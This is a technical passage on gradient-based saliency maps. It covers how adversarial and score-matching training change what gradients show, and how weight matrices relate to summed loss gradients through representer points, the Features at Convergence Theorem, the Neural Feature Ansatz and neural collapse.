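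| Keep the top or bottom pixels and retrain | Use, indirectly | The highlighted pixels carry more information about the label | The bottom pixels work as well or better |
| Add a region known to be irrelevant | Use | The map ignores that region | The map highlights it, as on BlockMNIST |
| Plant a trigger | Use | The method can find a strong, simple cue | Restoring the top pixels leaves the prediction unchanged |
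| Change the feature by the amount of interest and rerun the network | Use | The prediction relies on the feature for changes of that size | The output stays the same or moves the wrong way |

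## How training changes what the gradient shows

In the BlockMNIST experiment, the same method gave misleading maps for ordinary networks and accurate maps for networks trained to withstand adversarial changes, so the difference came from the training. This difference has several explanations, which affect whether a clearer map should also be considered more accurate.

### Gradients that look like objects

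An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial training prepares the network for such changes by minimising the average over the training images of

max L_y(x + δ), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε

For each image, the training software follows the loss gradient to find a change that raises the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

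Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared normally and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and fish. On CIFAR-10, one version of the adversarial training let each pixel change by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The loss gradients of the normally trained networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks traced the edges of the objects. The researchers only clipped and rescaled the gradient values for display. When they changed an image along the loss gradient for many steps, it came to resemble another class if the network was adversarially trained, and otherwise stayed a noisy copy of the original.

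Such gradients are known as perceptually aligned. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also reports them in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the input. At first, "aligned" meant little more than that the pictures looked right. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that claims about human alignment rest mostly on visualisations.

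### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. They define the alignment of an image x with a gradient g as

|x · g| / ‖g‖

which is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image. For a linear classifier with two classes and the score w · x, this is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. A more robust linear classifier therefore has weights that look more like its inputs.

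The same holds approximately for deeper networks if g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit minus the nearest rival's. In the network with fur and ears, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 1 at the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), and the gradient of this difference is (0, 2, −1). The alignment is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is also the distance to the nearest input at which cat and dog tie. The match is exact here because the same units stay active between the input and the tie and the network has no added constants, which would make the match less exact.

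To test this on real networks, Etmann and colleagues added the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss, which also makes a network more robust. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network with seven strengths of the penalty. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although on MNIST it levelled off. Across individual ImageNet images, alignment and distance had no visible correlation, so an image far from the boundary won't necessarily have a well-aligned map.

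High alignment is also weak evidence of a good explanation. A gradient perfectly aligned with the photograph would be a copy of it and would not show which parts the network uses. Guided backpropagation also partially recovers the input, yet it fails the randomisation tests. Etmann and colleagues caution against equating alignment with interpretability, because shifting the pixel values or switching to another colour space changes the alignment.

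### The logits as a model of the images

Srinivas and Fleuret start from a different question. If shift invariance allows logit gradients to be almost anything, why do they look sensible at all? Their answer treats a classifier as if it also described how likely each image is. Define a joint probability density of images and classes by

p(x, k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives p(k | x) = π_k, the usual softmax. If all classes are equally common, it also gives

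∇z_k = ∇ log p(x | k)

The logit gradient therefore shows which changes would make the image more typical of class k under this implicit density model. The loss gradient leaves out whatever makes the image more typical of images in general, because log π_k equals log p(x | k) − log p(x) plus a constant.

Ordinary training does not require the implicit density p(x) to be accurate, because adding the same term to every logit changes p(x) but not the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look sensible to the extent that this density happens to match the real distribution of images. To test this, they needed a way to improve or worsen the match.

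### Score matching and its opposite

Score matching fits the gradient of a log-density to that of the data. The true gradient is unknown, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that needs only the model:

average of [trace(∇² log p) + ½ ‖∇ log p‖²]

The trace is the sum of the log-density's second derivatives along each input feature, and minimising it makes the log-density curve downwards around real data. The other term keeps the slope small there. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance v, and the model is log p = −ax²/2 plus a constant. The objective is then −a + a²v/2, which is smallest at a = 1/v, where the model's variance equals the data's.

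Computing the trace for a large network takes a lot of computation. Srinivas and Fleuret approximate it by adding a little random noise to the image and measuring how the logit changes, which takes one extra forward pass. They also penalise very large traces, because training collapses otherwise. The opposite procedure, anti-score-matching, raises the trace up to a fixed limit. A third variant penalises only the squared length of the logit gradient.

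They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. To judge the implicit densities, they generated images from random inputs by gradient ascent on each class's logit. The GAN-test score is the share of these images that a separately trained classifier assigns to the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
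| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The logit gradients followed the same pattern visually, looking noisiest after anti-score-matching and clearest after score matching or the gradient-norm penalty. The ordinary network was a poor density model despite its high accuracy, since it assigned higher likelihood to noisy images than to real ones.

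These results support the hypothesis but don't show that density is the cause. Each change to the training also makes the logits smoother or rougher, and smoothness alone might explain the clearer maps. The success of the gradient-norm penalty supports this explanation. In the example with single numbers, this penalty alone would give a = 0, a completely flat density, yet on CIFAR-100 it beat score matching. Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised by this result and didn't explain it.

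Score matching is also sensitive to its settings. In a search over 20 combinations, the best reached a GAN-test score of 85.64% with an accuracy of 75.37%, but seven combinations scored below the ordinary network.

### Explaining one network with another's gradients

Clearer maps might still be less accurate, so Srinivas and Fleuret also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean pixel value and measured how much of the network's accuracy remained. They recommend using accuracy or probability for this test, because they interpret a change in a logit as only a change in the implicit density.

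When each network was tested with its own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched one did worst. But a network that tolerates noise may also cope better with replaced pixels. A second test therefore used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace, and ran only the ordinary network on the resulting images. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks again did best, and explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

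This result is a problem for anyone who wants a map to reflect one particular network, because the better maps came from different weights and so can't have succeeded by describing the ordinary network's hidden layers. They may have identified background that no competent classifier needs. Or the ordinary network's noisy gradients may select scattered pixels, and replacing those pixels creates a speckled pattern that confuses the network. Blurring the ordinary network's gradient map before choosing the pixels would test this second explanation.

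### Robustness off the data manifold

Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. A common idealisation treats them as points on a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient at each image into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. They prove that, for very small random noise,

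(mean squared change in output from the off-surface noise) / (mean squared change from all the noise) = ‖off-surface gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖²

For example, if the surface runs along the first of two axes and the gradient is (3, 1), noise of variance σ² in each direction causes a mean squared change of 10σ², of which σ² comes from the off-surface noise. Both ratios are therefore 0.1. A network is relatively insensitive to off-surface noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface.

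Penalising the gradient should push a network towards this state. The output has to change along the surface for the network to tell real images apart, so shrinking that part of the gradient tends to raise the cross-entropy loss. The penalty can shrink the part that points off the surface without this effect, because there are no training images there. Srinivas and colleagues admit that this argument isn't a proof.

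Experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 tested this, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the surface. As robust training got stronger, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. Perceptual alignment peaked at an intermediate training strength, so more robustness doesn't always give better maps.

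A second theorem states that the gradients of the Bayes classifier, which gives the true probability of each class for every image, lie entirely in the image's signal. The signal is the part that carries information about the class, and the rest is a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label. In an experiment on digits with an added letter "A" as the distractor, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

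The theorem is less helpful when every part of the image is relevant. In a dataset with many varied classes, even the background may be evidence for some of them, so a perfect classifier's gradient could highlight the whole image.

The measure of perceptual alignment has a related weakness. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier's gradients for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues compared the networks' gradients with those of the log-density from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. That density describes the whole image, including distractors, so a network's gradient can closely resemble the log-density's gradient and still highlight features that don't matter to the classification.

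### Why robust maps are sparse

Adversarial training also tends to concentrate saliency maps on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to how the training limits the adversary. If each feature may change by at most ε, the adversary can lower a linear score w · x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this adversary favours a small sum, which tends to set many weights to zero.

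Suppose one feature always equals the label, 1 or −1, and a second always equals half of it. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both give a score equal to the label. Their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.2 respectively, so training against an adversary with a limit on the change to each feature favours (1, 0). If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, training favours (0.8, 0.4), because that weight vector has length 0.89 rather than 1. The two classifiers agree on all the data, and the gradient of the first is sparse only because of how training measured the size of a change.

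Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the hidden layer grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among such classifiers, this one minimises a combination of average gradient size and complexity. Their training objective equals the adversarial training objective only for certain losses, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deep networks trained with cross-entropy.

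Sparser maps are not necessarily more stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels dominate. Their other measure, relative output stability, is worse (higher) when the map changes a lot although the logits hardly change. They also tried adding a layer that blurs the early activation maps. The results for logit gradients were:

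| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
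| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

In a study, 65 participants judged the maps from the blurred networks to be more sufficient and trustworthy. But on all three datasets, these maps were slightly less stable relative to the logits than those of the ordinary network. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, so one kind of stability can increase while the other decreases.

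### Gradient structure in newer models

The link between robustness and orderly loss gradients extends to models that combine images and language. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the edges in an image with the edges in its loss-gradient map and ranks models' robustness by how much the two overlap. For models that answer questions about images, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the words in the model's own answer.

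Wang and colleagues tested 38 models with a few unlabelled images unrelated to the models' tasks. On average, the ranking put 83.72% of pairs in the same order as actual attacks did, compared with about half for a random ranking. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values greatly reduced the agreement, so the arrangement of the values matters as well as their sizes. The link is only empirical, as they acknowledge, and the overlap does not show whether the highlighted edges matter to the answer.

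Inside language models, the loss gradient can be concentrated in a few directions that overlap little with those that matter for prediction. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) examined loss gradients at the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. In OLMo-2-1B during supervised fine-tuning, 50 of 2,048 directions contained 55% to 59% of the gradients' variance. But across the training settings studied, the dominant directions' overlap with the subspace that the paper associates with prediction was only 0.026 to 0.035, slightly above the baseline of 0.024. The weights that produce these outputs do have a prediction-related structure, which apparently forms at a particular stage of training.

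One likely reason is that a training gradient describes what would still reduce the loss, so anything the network already does well contributes little to the gradient. The structure of the gradients late in training is therefore a poor guide to everything the network has learned.

### A truer account or a different network?

These results could mean that better training makes the gradient describe the representation more accurately, or that it produces a different representation whose gradients people find easier to read. A simple model from Tsipras and colleagues shows how the second can happen without making the explanation any more accurate.

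Suppose the label is 1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 others is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 times the label. Averaging these weak features predicts the label more than 99.99% of the time, but an adversary who shifts each one by 0.08 toward the opposite label makes the prediction almost always wrong. Adversarial training of a linear classifier gives 95% accuracy with or without the adversary, the same as using the strong feature alone.

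The averaging classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on one. The second gradient is easier to read, but both describe their classifiers exactly, because each classifier is linear and its gradient is its list of weights.

Adversarial training also changes what real networks rely on. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this without using gradients. They took photographs that a network had classified correctly, redrew them in the style of paintings, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the shapes, and counted how many the network still recognised. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the ordinary network recognised 7.25% and the adversarially trained ones between 15.07% and 21.05%.

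Lower accuracy on normal photographs doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and Zhu stopped training another ordinary network early, so that its accuracy was similar to that of the robust networks, and it recognised only 7.16% of the redrawn images. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes the representation depend less on texture. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training a network directly to have aligned gradients made it more robust, so this training changed the network's behaviour as well as its maps.

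Some evidence also supports the first reading. On ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues' penalty seemed to make the networks closer to linear, and the gradient of a more linear function stays accurate over larger changes to the input. The robust networks' gradients on BlockMNIST also matched what those networks used. This makes the gradient a better explanation of the new network, but it doesn't help explain the old one.

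The noise in an ordinary network's gradient is not necessarily an error. Adversarial examples exist because tiny changes that look meaningless can alter the output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) considers it still uncertain whether the noise encodes learned features or comes from the limits of the method.

A fuller version of Srinivas and Fleuret's second test could help separate the readings. It would use each network's gradients to explain itself and every other network, with all maps blurred to the same degree. If each network's own gradients explained it best, and by a wider margin after robust training, that would favour the first reading. If the robust gradients explained every network best, they would mostly reflect the images. The published test covers only the ordinary network, which the robust gradients explained best.

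For now, the evidence for a changed representation is stronger, but the change doesn't necessarily make maps readable outside vision. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), robust features in other kinds of data don't match human-perceptible patterns as they do in images, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

### Models already in use

Retraining can't explain a model that is already deployed, because it replaces the model. In Bhusal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, so the two networks must have disagreed on at least 10.4% of the test images. On ImageNette, they must have disagreed on at least 25.5%. Even where two networks agree, they may rely on different features, and their hidden layers can differ almost arbitrarily, as Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks.

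Using a retrained model's maps to explain the deployed classifier is most dangerous when the purpose is to find a fault. If the deployed classifier recognises horses by a watermark and the retrained version doesn't, the new maps won't highlight the watermark and the fault will go unnoticed.

SmoothGrad does not change the model's weights. Its map is the gradient of the average output over noisy copies of the image, so it describes a smoothed version of the original model. It can miss sensitivities that the smoothing removes, including some that an attacker could exploit. Any feature it highlights still needs to be checked on the original model.

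## Reading the learned features from gradients summed over many examples

The loss gradient at one image reveals little about a network's hidden layers, but the gradients at all the training images together can determine its weights. If training included weight decay and has converged, every weight matrix is exactly a sum of these gradients, each multiplied by a list of activations.

### Weights as sums of loss gradients

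Take any layer that computes a = Wh, where h is the list of activations coming in. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty on large weights:

(1/n) Σ_i L_i + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Write g_i for the loss gradient at a for training example i, computed with the true label. By the chain rule, the derivative of L_i with respect to W is g_i h_iᵀ, a table that multiplies every entry of g_i by every entry of h_i. At a stationary point the derivative of the whole expression is zero:

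(1/n) Σ_i g_i h_iᵀ + 2λW = 0

and therefore

W = −(1/(2λn)) Σ_i g_i h_iᵀ

We can check this with a single weight. Let h = 1, let the loss be log(1 + e^(−w)) and let λ = 0.1. A larger w lowers the loss but raises the penalty, and their sum is smallest at w ≈ 1.18. The loss gradient there is about −0.235, and dividing its negative by 2λ = 0.2 recovers w.

The identity holds for any layer of this form, however nonlinear the rest of the network is. Examples that the network classifies with near certainty add almost nothing to the sum, because their loss gradients are close to zero. The weights therefore depend mostly on the examples with the largest remaining errors.

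With cross-entropy, the entries of each g_i at the output layer sum to zero, so the class weights w_1, …, w_K do too. Each logit gradient then has exactly the direction of the mean contrast. If the same vector is added to every w_k, further training with weight decay removes it. A shared shift that bypasses the class weights, like the one Lerma and Lucas added to VGG19, can remain.

### Representer points

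Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, apply the identity to the last layer to explain a prediction by training examples. Leaving out the constants b_k, the logits for a new input x are

z(x) = W p(x) = Σ_i α_i (p(x_i) · p(x)), with α_i = −g_i / (2λn)

Each training example's contribution is the similarity between its penultimate activations and those of x, multiplied by α_i, which has one entry per class. With cross-entropy, the entry for the example's own label is positive, and the entry for any other class k is −π_k/(2λn), where π_k is the probability the network gives to k on that training example. A training photograph of a cat raises the cat logit of similar images and lowers their dog logit. Both effects are stronger if the network still gives the photograph a low probability of being a cat and a high probability of being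 a dog. Yeh and colleagues call the positive contributions excitatory and the negative ones inhibitory.

The inhibitory examples helped explain some of the network's mistakes. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Those images showed antelopes next to other animals but had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant", so they had trained the network to suppress "antelope" when an antelope was in the picture.

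The method is also fast. After a few seconds of preparation, it took 0.10 seconds on average to find the contributions of all CIFAR-10 training images to one prediction. Influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a training image were weighted differently, took 267 seconds. For over 30% of the test images, they returned exactly zero for every training image. Yeh and colleagues attribute these zeros to flat regions of the loss, which is another case of the saturation problem.

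The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the last layer is rarely at a stationary point when training stops. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer to copy the network's own probabilities under the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the copy's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the original's. But g_i then measures the difference between the copy and the original, not between the prediction and the label. A large α_i therefore marks an image on which the penalised copy matches the original poorly, and that image need not have shaped the original network.

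The survey also objects that using only the last layer can miss influences visible in other layers. It is still unclear which layer is best. One proposed criterion is cancellation, in which gradients from different examples oppose each other and leave a small net change in the weights. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) tested this criterion on language models and found little or no correlation between the amount of cancellation in a layer and how well that layer's influence estimates worked for filtering training data.

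Differentiating the formula for the logits splits a saliency map into one map per training example:

∇z_c(x) = Σ_i α_ic ∇(p(x_i) · p(x))

Yeh and colleagues show this for a zebra photograph whose map focused on the face. The training image with the clearest zebra face contributed the part of the map most concentrated on the face, while other training images contributed more of the background.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) objects that it is unclear how representer points could explain the loss on a test example. The gradient of that loss, at least, splits just as exactly:

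∇L_y(x) = −(1/(2λn)) Σ_i (g_i · g) ∇(p(x_i) · p(x))

where g is the loss gradient at the logits for x itself. A training example has a large coefficient if the network's remaining error on it resembles its error on x. The split is pure algebra, so it can show where a map came from but not whether the map is a good one. The parts of a misleading map add up to the same misleading map.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

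Multiplying the stationarity identity by Wᵀ moves it one step back in the network. The product Wᵀg_i is the loss gradient at the layer's input h. Calling it u_i gives

WᵀW = −(1/(2λn)) Σ_i u_i h_iᵀ

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) proves this result, with a factor of 1/(λn) because it defines the penalty as (λ/2)‖W‖². In the one-weight example, u is 1.18 × −0.235 = −0.277, and dividing its magnitude by 0.2 gives 1.39, which is w².

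WᵀW is a useful summary of what a layer has learned. For two inputs with activations h and h′, the dot product of the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity is hᵀWᵀWh′. WᵀW therefore determines all lengths, distances and angles among these outputs, and leaves only rotations and reflections of the hidden units undetermined.

The diagonal has an even simpler meaning. Entry j is the sum of the squared weights leaving feature j, so for every feature

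average over training examples of −u_ij h_ij = 2λ × (squared weights leaving feature j)

The left side is gradient times input for the negative loss. In the first layer, a pixel's average attribution is therefore proportional to the squared weights attached to that pixel. For a single image, the attribution can be positive or negative and of any size.

The theorem holds at every stationary point, including one reached by training on shuffled labels. Agreement between the two sides therefore shows that training has converged, but not that the network has learned anything sensible. Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the theorem on fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with squared error instead of cross-entropy. After training converged, the two sides were highly correlated in every layer.

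### The Neural Feature Ansatz

An older proposal uses the gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer, and Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, guessed that

WᵀW ∝ average over training examples of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output at the layer's input h. With several outputs, one adds up their outer products. For a gradient of (2, 1), the outer product has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), so the diagonal holds the squared sensitivities. The average is known as the AGOP, for average gradient outer product. Later versions raise it to some power.

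| Relation | What one averages over the training set | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Features at Convergence Theorem | Loss gradient at h times the activations h | At any stationary point with weight decay |
| Neural Feature Ansatz | Outer product of output gradients, then raised to a power | In some special cases, such as balanced linear networks |
| Equivariant version of the ansatz | Outer product of loss gradients | Under the assumptions of the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, below |

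The first layer's WᵀW often correlates strongly with the AGOP. The correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 on four tasks with photographs of faces, and its median was above 0.85 on 121 tasks with tabular data. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices. These steps matter because the two matrices can be similar before any learning. In one of the linear networks in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025), their cosine similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000.

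Averages of this kind are good at exposing faults that affect a whole dataset. One network detected lipstick in photographs with an accuracy of 90.79%, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the highlighted eye region lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance, which is direct evidence that the network used that region. The eyes show up in the AGOP because they are in roughly the same place in every portrait, so their gradients add up instead of spreading over the image.

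Tansley and colleagues prove the ansatz, with power 1/L, for linear networks with L layers that start out balanced, meaning that W_l W_lᵀ equals W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1} for each pair of neighbouring layers. For example, if a network has two layers and each is a single weight of 3, the output's derivative is 9 and the AGOP is 81. The square root of the AGOP is then 9, which is the square of the first weight.

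Their counterexample for nonlinear networks is f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. Each hidden unit depends on one feature, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. The gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each for a quarter of the inputs, so the AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). No power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW, although the network fits its target perfectly.

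Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly, with power 1. That unit has no effect on the output, so the ansatz can hold because of weights the network doesn't use. Weight decay would shrink them to zero, and the Features at Convergence Theorem excludes them.

### Where the two disagree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed data on which the two relations give different predictions for WᵀW. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the first two features dominate the AGOP. But the network needs much larger weights for x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient of 1. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the sum in their theorem and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

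The theorem succeeds because it includes the remaining errors. Weight decay slightly shrinks the network's response to x₃x₄, which leaves errors on the rare inputs, and those errors balance the penalty on the large weights. The AGOP describes the network's behaviour correctly, since small changes to x₁ and x₂ do matter most on nearly all of the data, but it fails here as a guide to the weights.

On ordinary data, the AGOP and the theorem's sum seem to find similarly useful features. Recursive feature machines alternate between fitting a simple predictor and rescaling the inputs by a matrix computed from the predictor's gradients. Over 120 tabular datasets, their average accuracy was 85.10% with the AGOP as that matrix, 85.22% with the theorem's sum, and 83.71% without rescaling.

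### Activations, weights and gradients in alignment

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, make a broader conjecture, the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. On each side of a fully connected layer, it says that three matrices become proportional during training:

| Side of the layer | Activations | Loss gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
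| Output, a | average of a aᵀ | average of g gᵀ | WWᵀ |
| Input, h | average of h hᵀ | average of u uᵀ | WᵀW |

The proposed mechanism is a balance between random variation in the training gradients, which spreads the activations out, and weight decay, which contracts them. Ziyin and colleagues prove all six alignments for a local minimum at which these averages have stopped changing, assuming that activations and gradients have about the same length for every example. They explain that this rarely happens completely because training on small batches keeps moving the weights, especially in early layers.

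The measurements fit that description. In the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, the alignment between activations and gradients held well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones.

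The hypothesis limits where the loss gradient of an individual training input can point. The average of g gᵀ along a direction is the average squared component of g, so if it is zero, every training example's loss gradient is zero along that direction. If the activations are aligned with the gradients, the two vanish along the same directions, so each gradient lies within the subspace that the activations occupy. Under perfect alignment, the hundreds of penultimate-layer dimensions in which the loss gradient is always zero would also contain no information about the training images.

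This doesn't determine which way the gradient points within that subspace. On average, the loss gradient is larger along directions in which the activations vary more, which somewhat supports the common practice of studying a layer's principal components. But a single image's gradient can lie mainly along a direction in which the activations vary little.

The loss-gradient alignment on the input side, between the average of u uᵀ and WᵀW, is the equivariant version of the ansatz. It has an advantage over the AGOP because it doesn't change when we rescale or mix the outputs and undo this inside the loss. But the loss gradient also saturates, and squaring it makes the effect stronger. With similar contrasts, an example with a probability of 0.9 for the true label counts about 100 times as much as one with 0.99.

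### Neural collapse

The clearest case of alignment is at the penultimate layer of a classifier trained well past the point of perfect accuracy. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, training them with cross-entropy and weight decay. As training continued, they observed four tendencies:

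- The penultimate activations of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees between the means.
- The class weights w_k line up with these centred class means.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

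Ziyin and colleagues prove that neural collapse and their hypothesis are equivalent for a perfect classifier if the loss gradients at the outputs vary equally and independently in all directions. With cross-entropy, that condition can hold only approximately, because the entries of those gradients always sum to zero.

Complete collapse would make the loss gradient at the penultimate layer very simple. By symmetry, the network gives every wrong class the same probability, and the class weights add up to zero. For a training image of class c, the loss gradient is then

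−(1 − π_c) × K/(K − 1) × w_c

For example, with three classes and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss gradient is −0.15w_c. The logit gradient, the mean contrast, the weighted contrast and the centred activations therefore all point in the same direction. The gradient reveals the activations completely, but only because they no longer contain any information except the class.

That simplicity makes the explanation less informative. In a collapsed network with the classes "cat", "dog" and "car", a training photograph of a cat is as far from "dog" as from "car", so its gradient at the penultimate layer can't isolate what separates cats from dogs.

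Real networks are only partly like this. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), collapse is gradual and begins before training accuracy is perfect. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network can collapse on its training images but not on test images, and that networks that collapse more in training sometimes perform worse on new data. The photographs of birds that resemble two species are test images of this kind, and the choice of contrast made a large difference for them.

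Collapse also does little to determine the pixel map, because it constrains the activations at the training images but not how fast they change when a pixel changes. Two images of the same class can therefore have identical penultimate gradients and very different saliency maps.

### Why the sum doesn't validate one map

All these relations concern totals or averages, and many different sets of maps could produce the same ones. For example, the input gradients of MNIST's 60,000 training images, at 784 pixels each, contain about 47 million numbers, while the first layer's WᵀW has about 615,000 entries.

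The theorem and the ansatz can both hold exactly while every individual map misleads, as a small example shows. Suppose a linear classifier with score w · x has four training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) with label 1, and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with label −1. Training it with the loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) and λ = 0.05 gives w = (1.18, 1.18). WᵀW, the sum in the Features at Convergence Theorem and the AGOP are then all equal, with every entry 1.39.

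The loss gradient at (1, 0), however, is (−0.277, −0.277), which marks both features equally although only the first carried the label. Shah and colleagues found this same leakage in BlockMNIST. The two features do matter equally over the whole dataset, so the average describes the network correctly but not its response to this input. Multiplying by the input would correct the map here, because the second feature is zero, but the uninformative block in BlockMNIST isn't blank.

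Radhakrishnan and colleagues also distinguish methods that find what matters for one data point from their own matrices, which capture the features a network selects across all data points.

The sums also cover only the training examples, with their true labels. A user usually wants to explain a new input with its predicted label, and the sums don't include that gradient. The map for a new input could therefore change completely without affecting any of these relations. The tests that change the input and rerun the network are needed to check whether the map highlights what the prediction relies on.

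### Without weight decay or before convergence

Weight decay does more than make the algebra convenient. In the one-weight example, reducing it gives:

| λ | Weight w | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | −0.235 |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | −0.056 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | −0.009 |

As λ decreases, the gradient shrinks and the weight grows, but dividing the gradient by λ still recovers the weight. At λ = 0, the formula divides by zero, and there is no stationary point because a larger weight always lowers the loss.

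Plain gradient descent adds a multiple of −g hᵀ to the weights at each step, so the final weights equal the initial ones plus the sum of all those steps. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this identity to rewrite a linear layer as a memory of its whole training history. If the one-weight example starts at zero with a step size of 1 and no weight decay, the first two gradients are −0.5 and −0.38, so the weight after two steps is 0.88. The identity requires neither weight decay nor convergence, but it uses the gradients from every earlier stage of training, and gradients computed from the finished network can't replace them.

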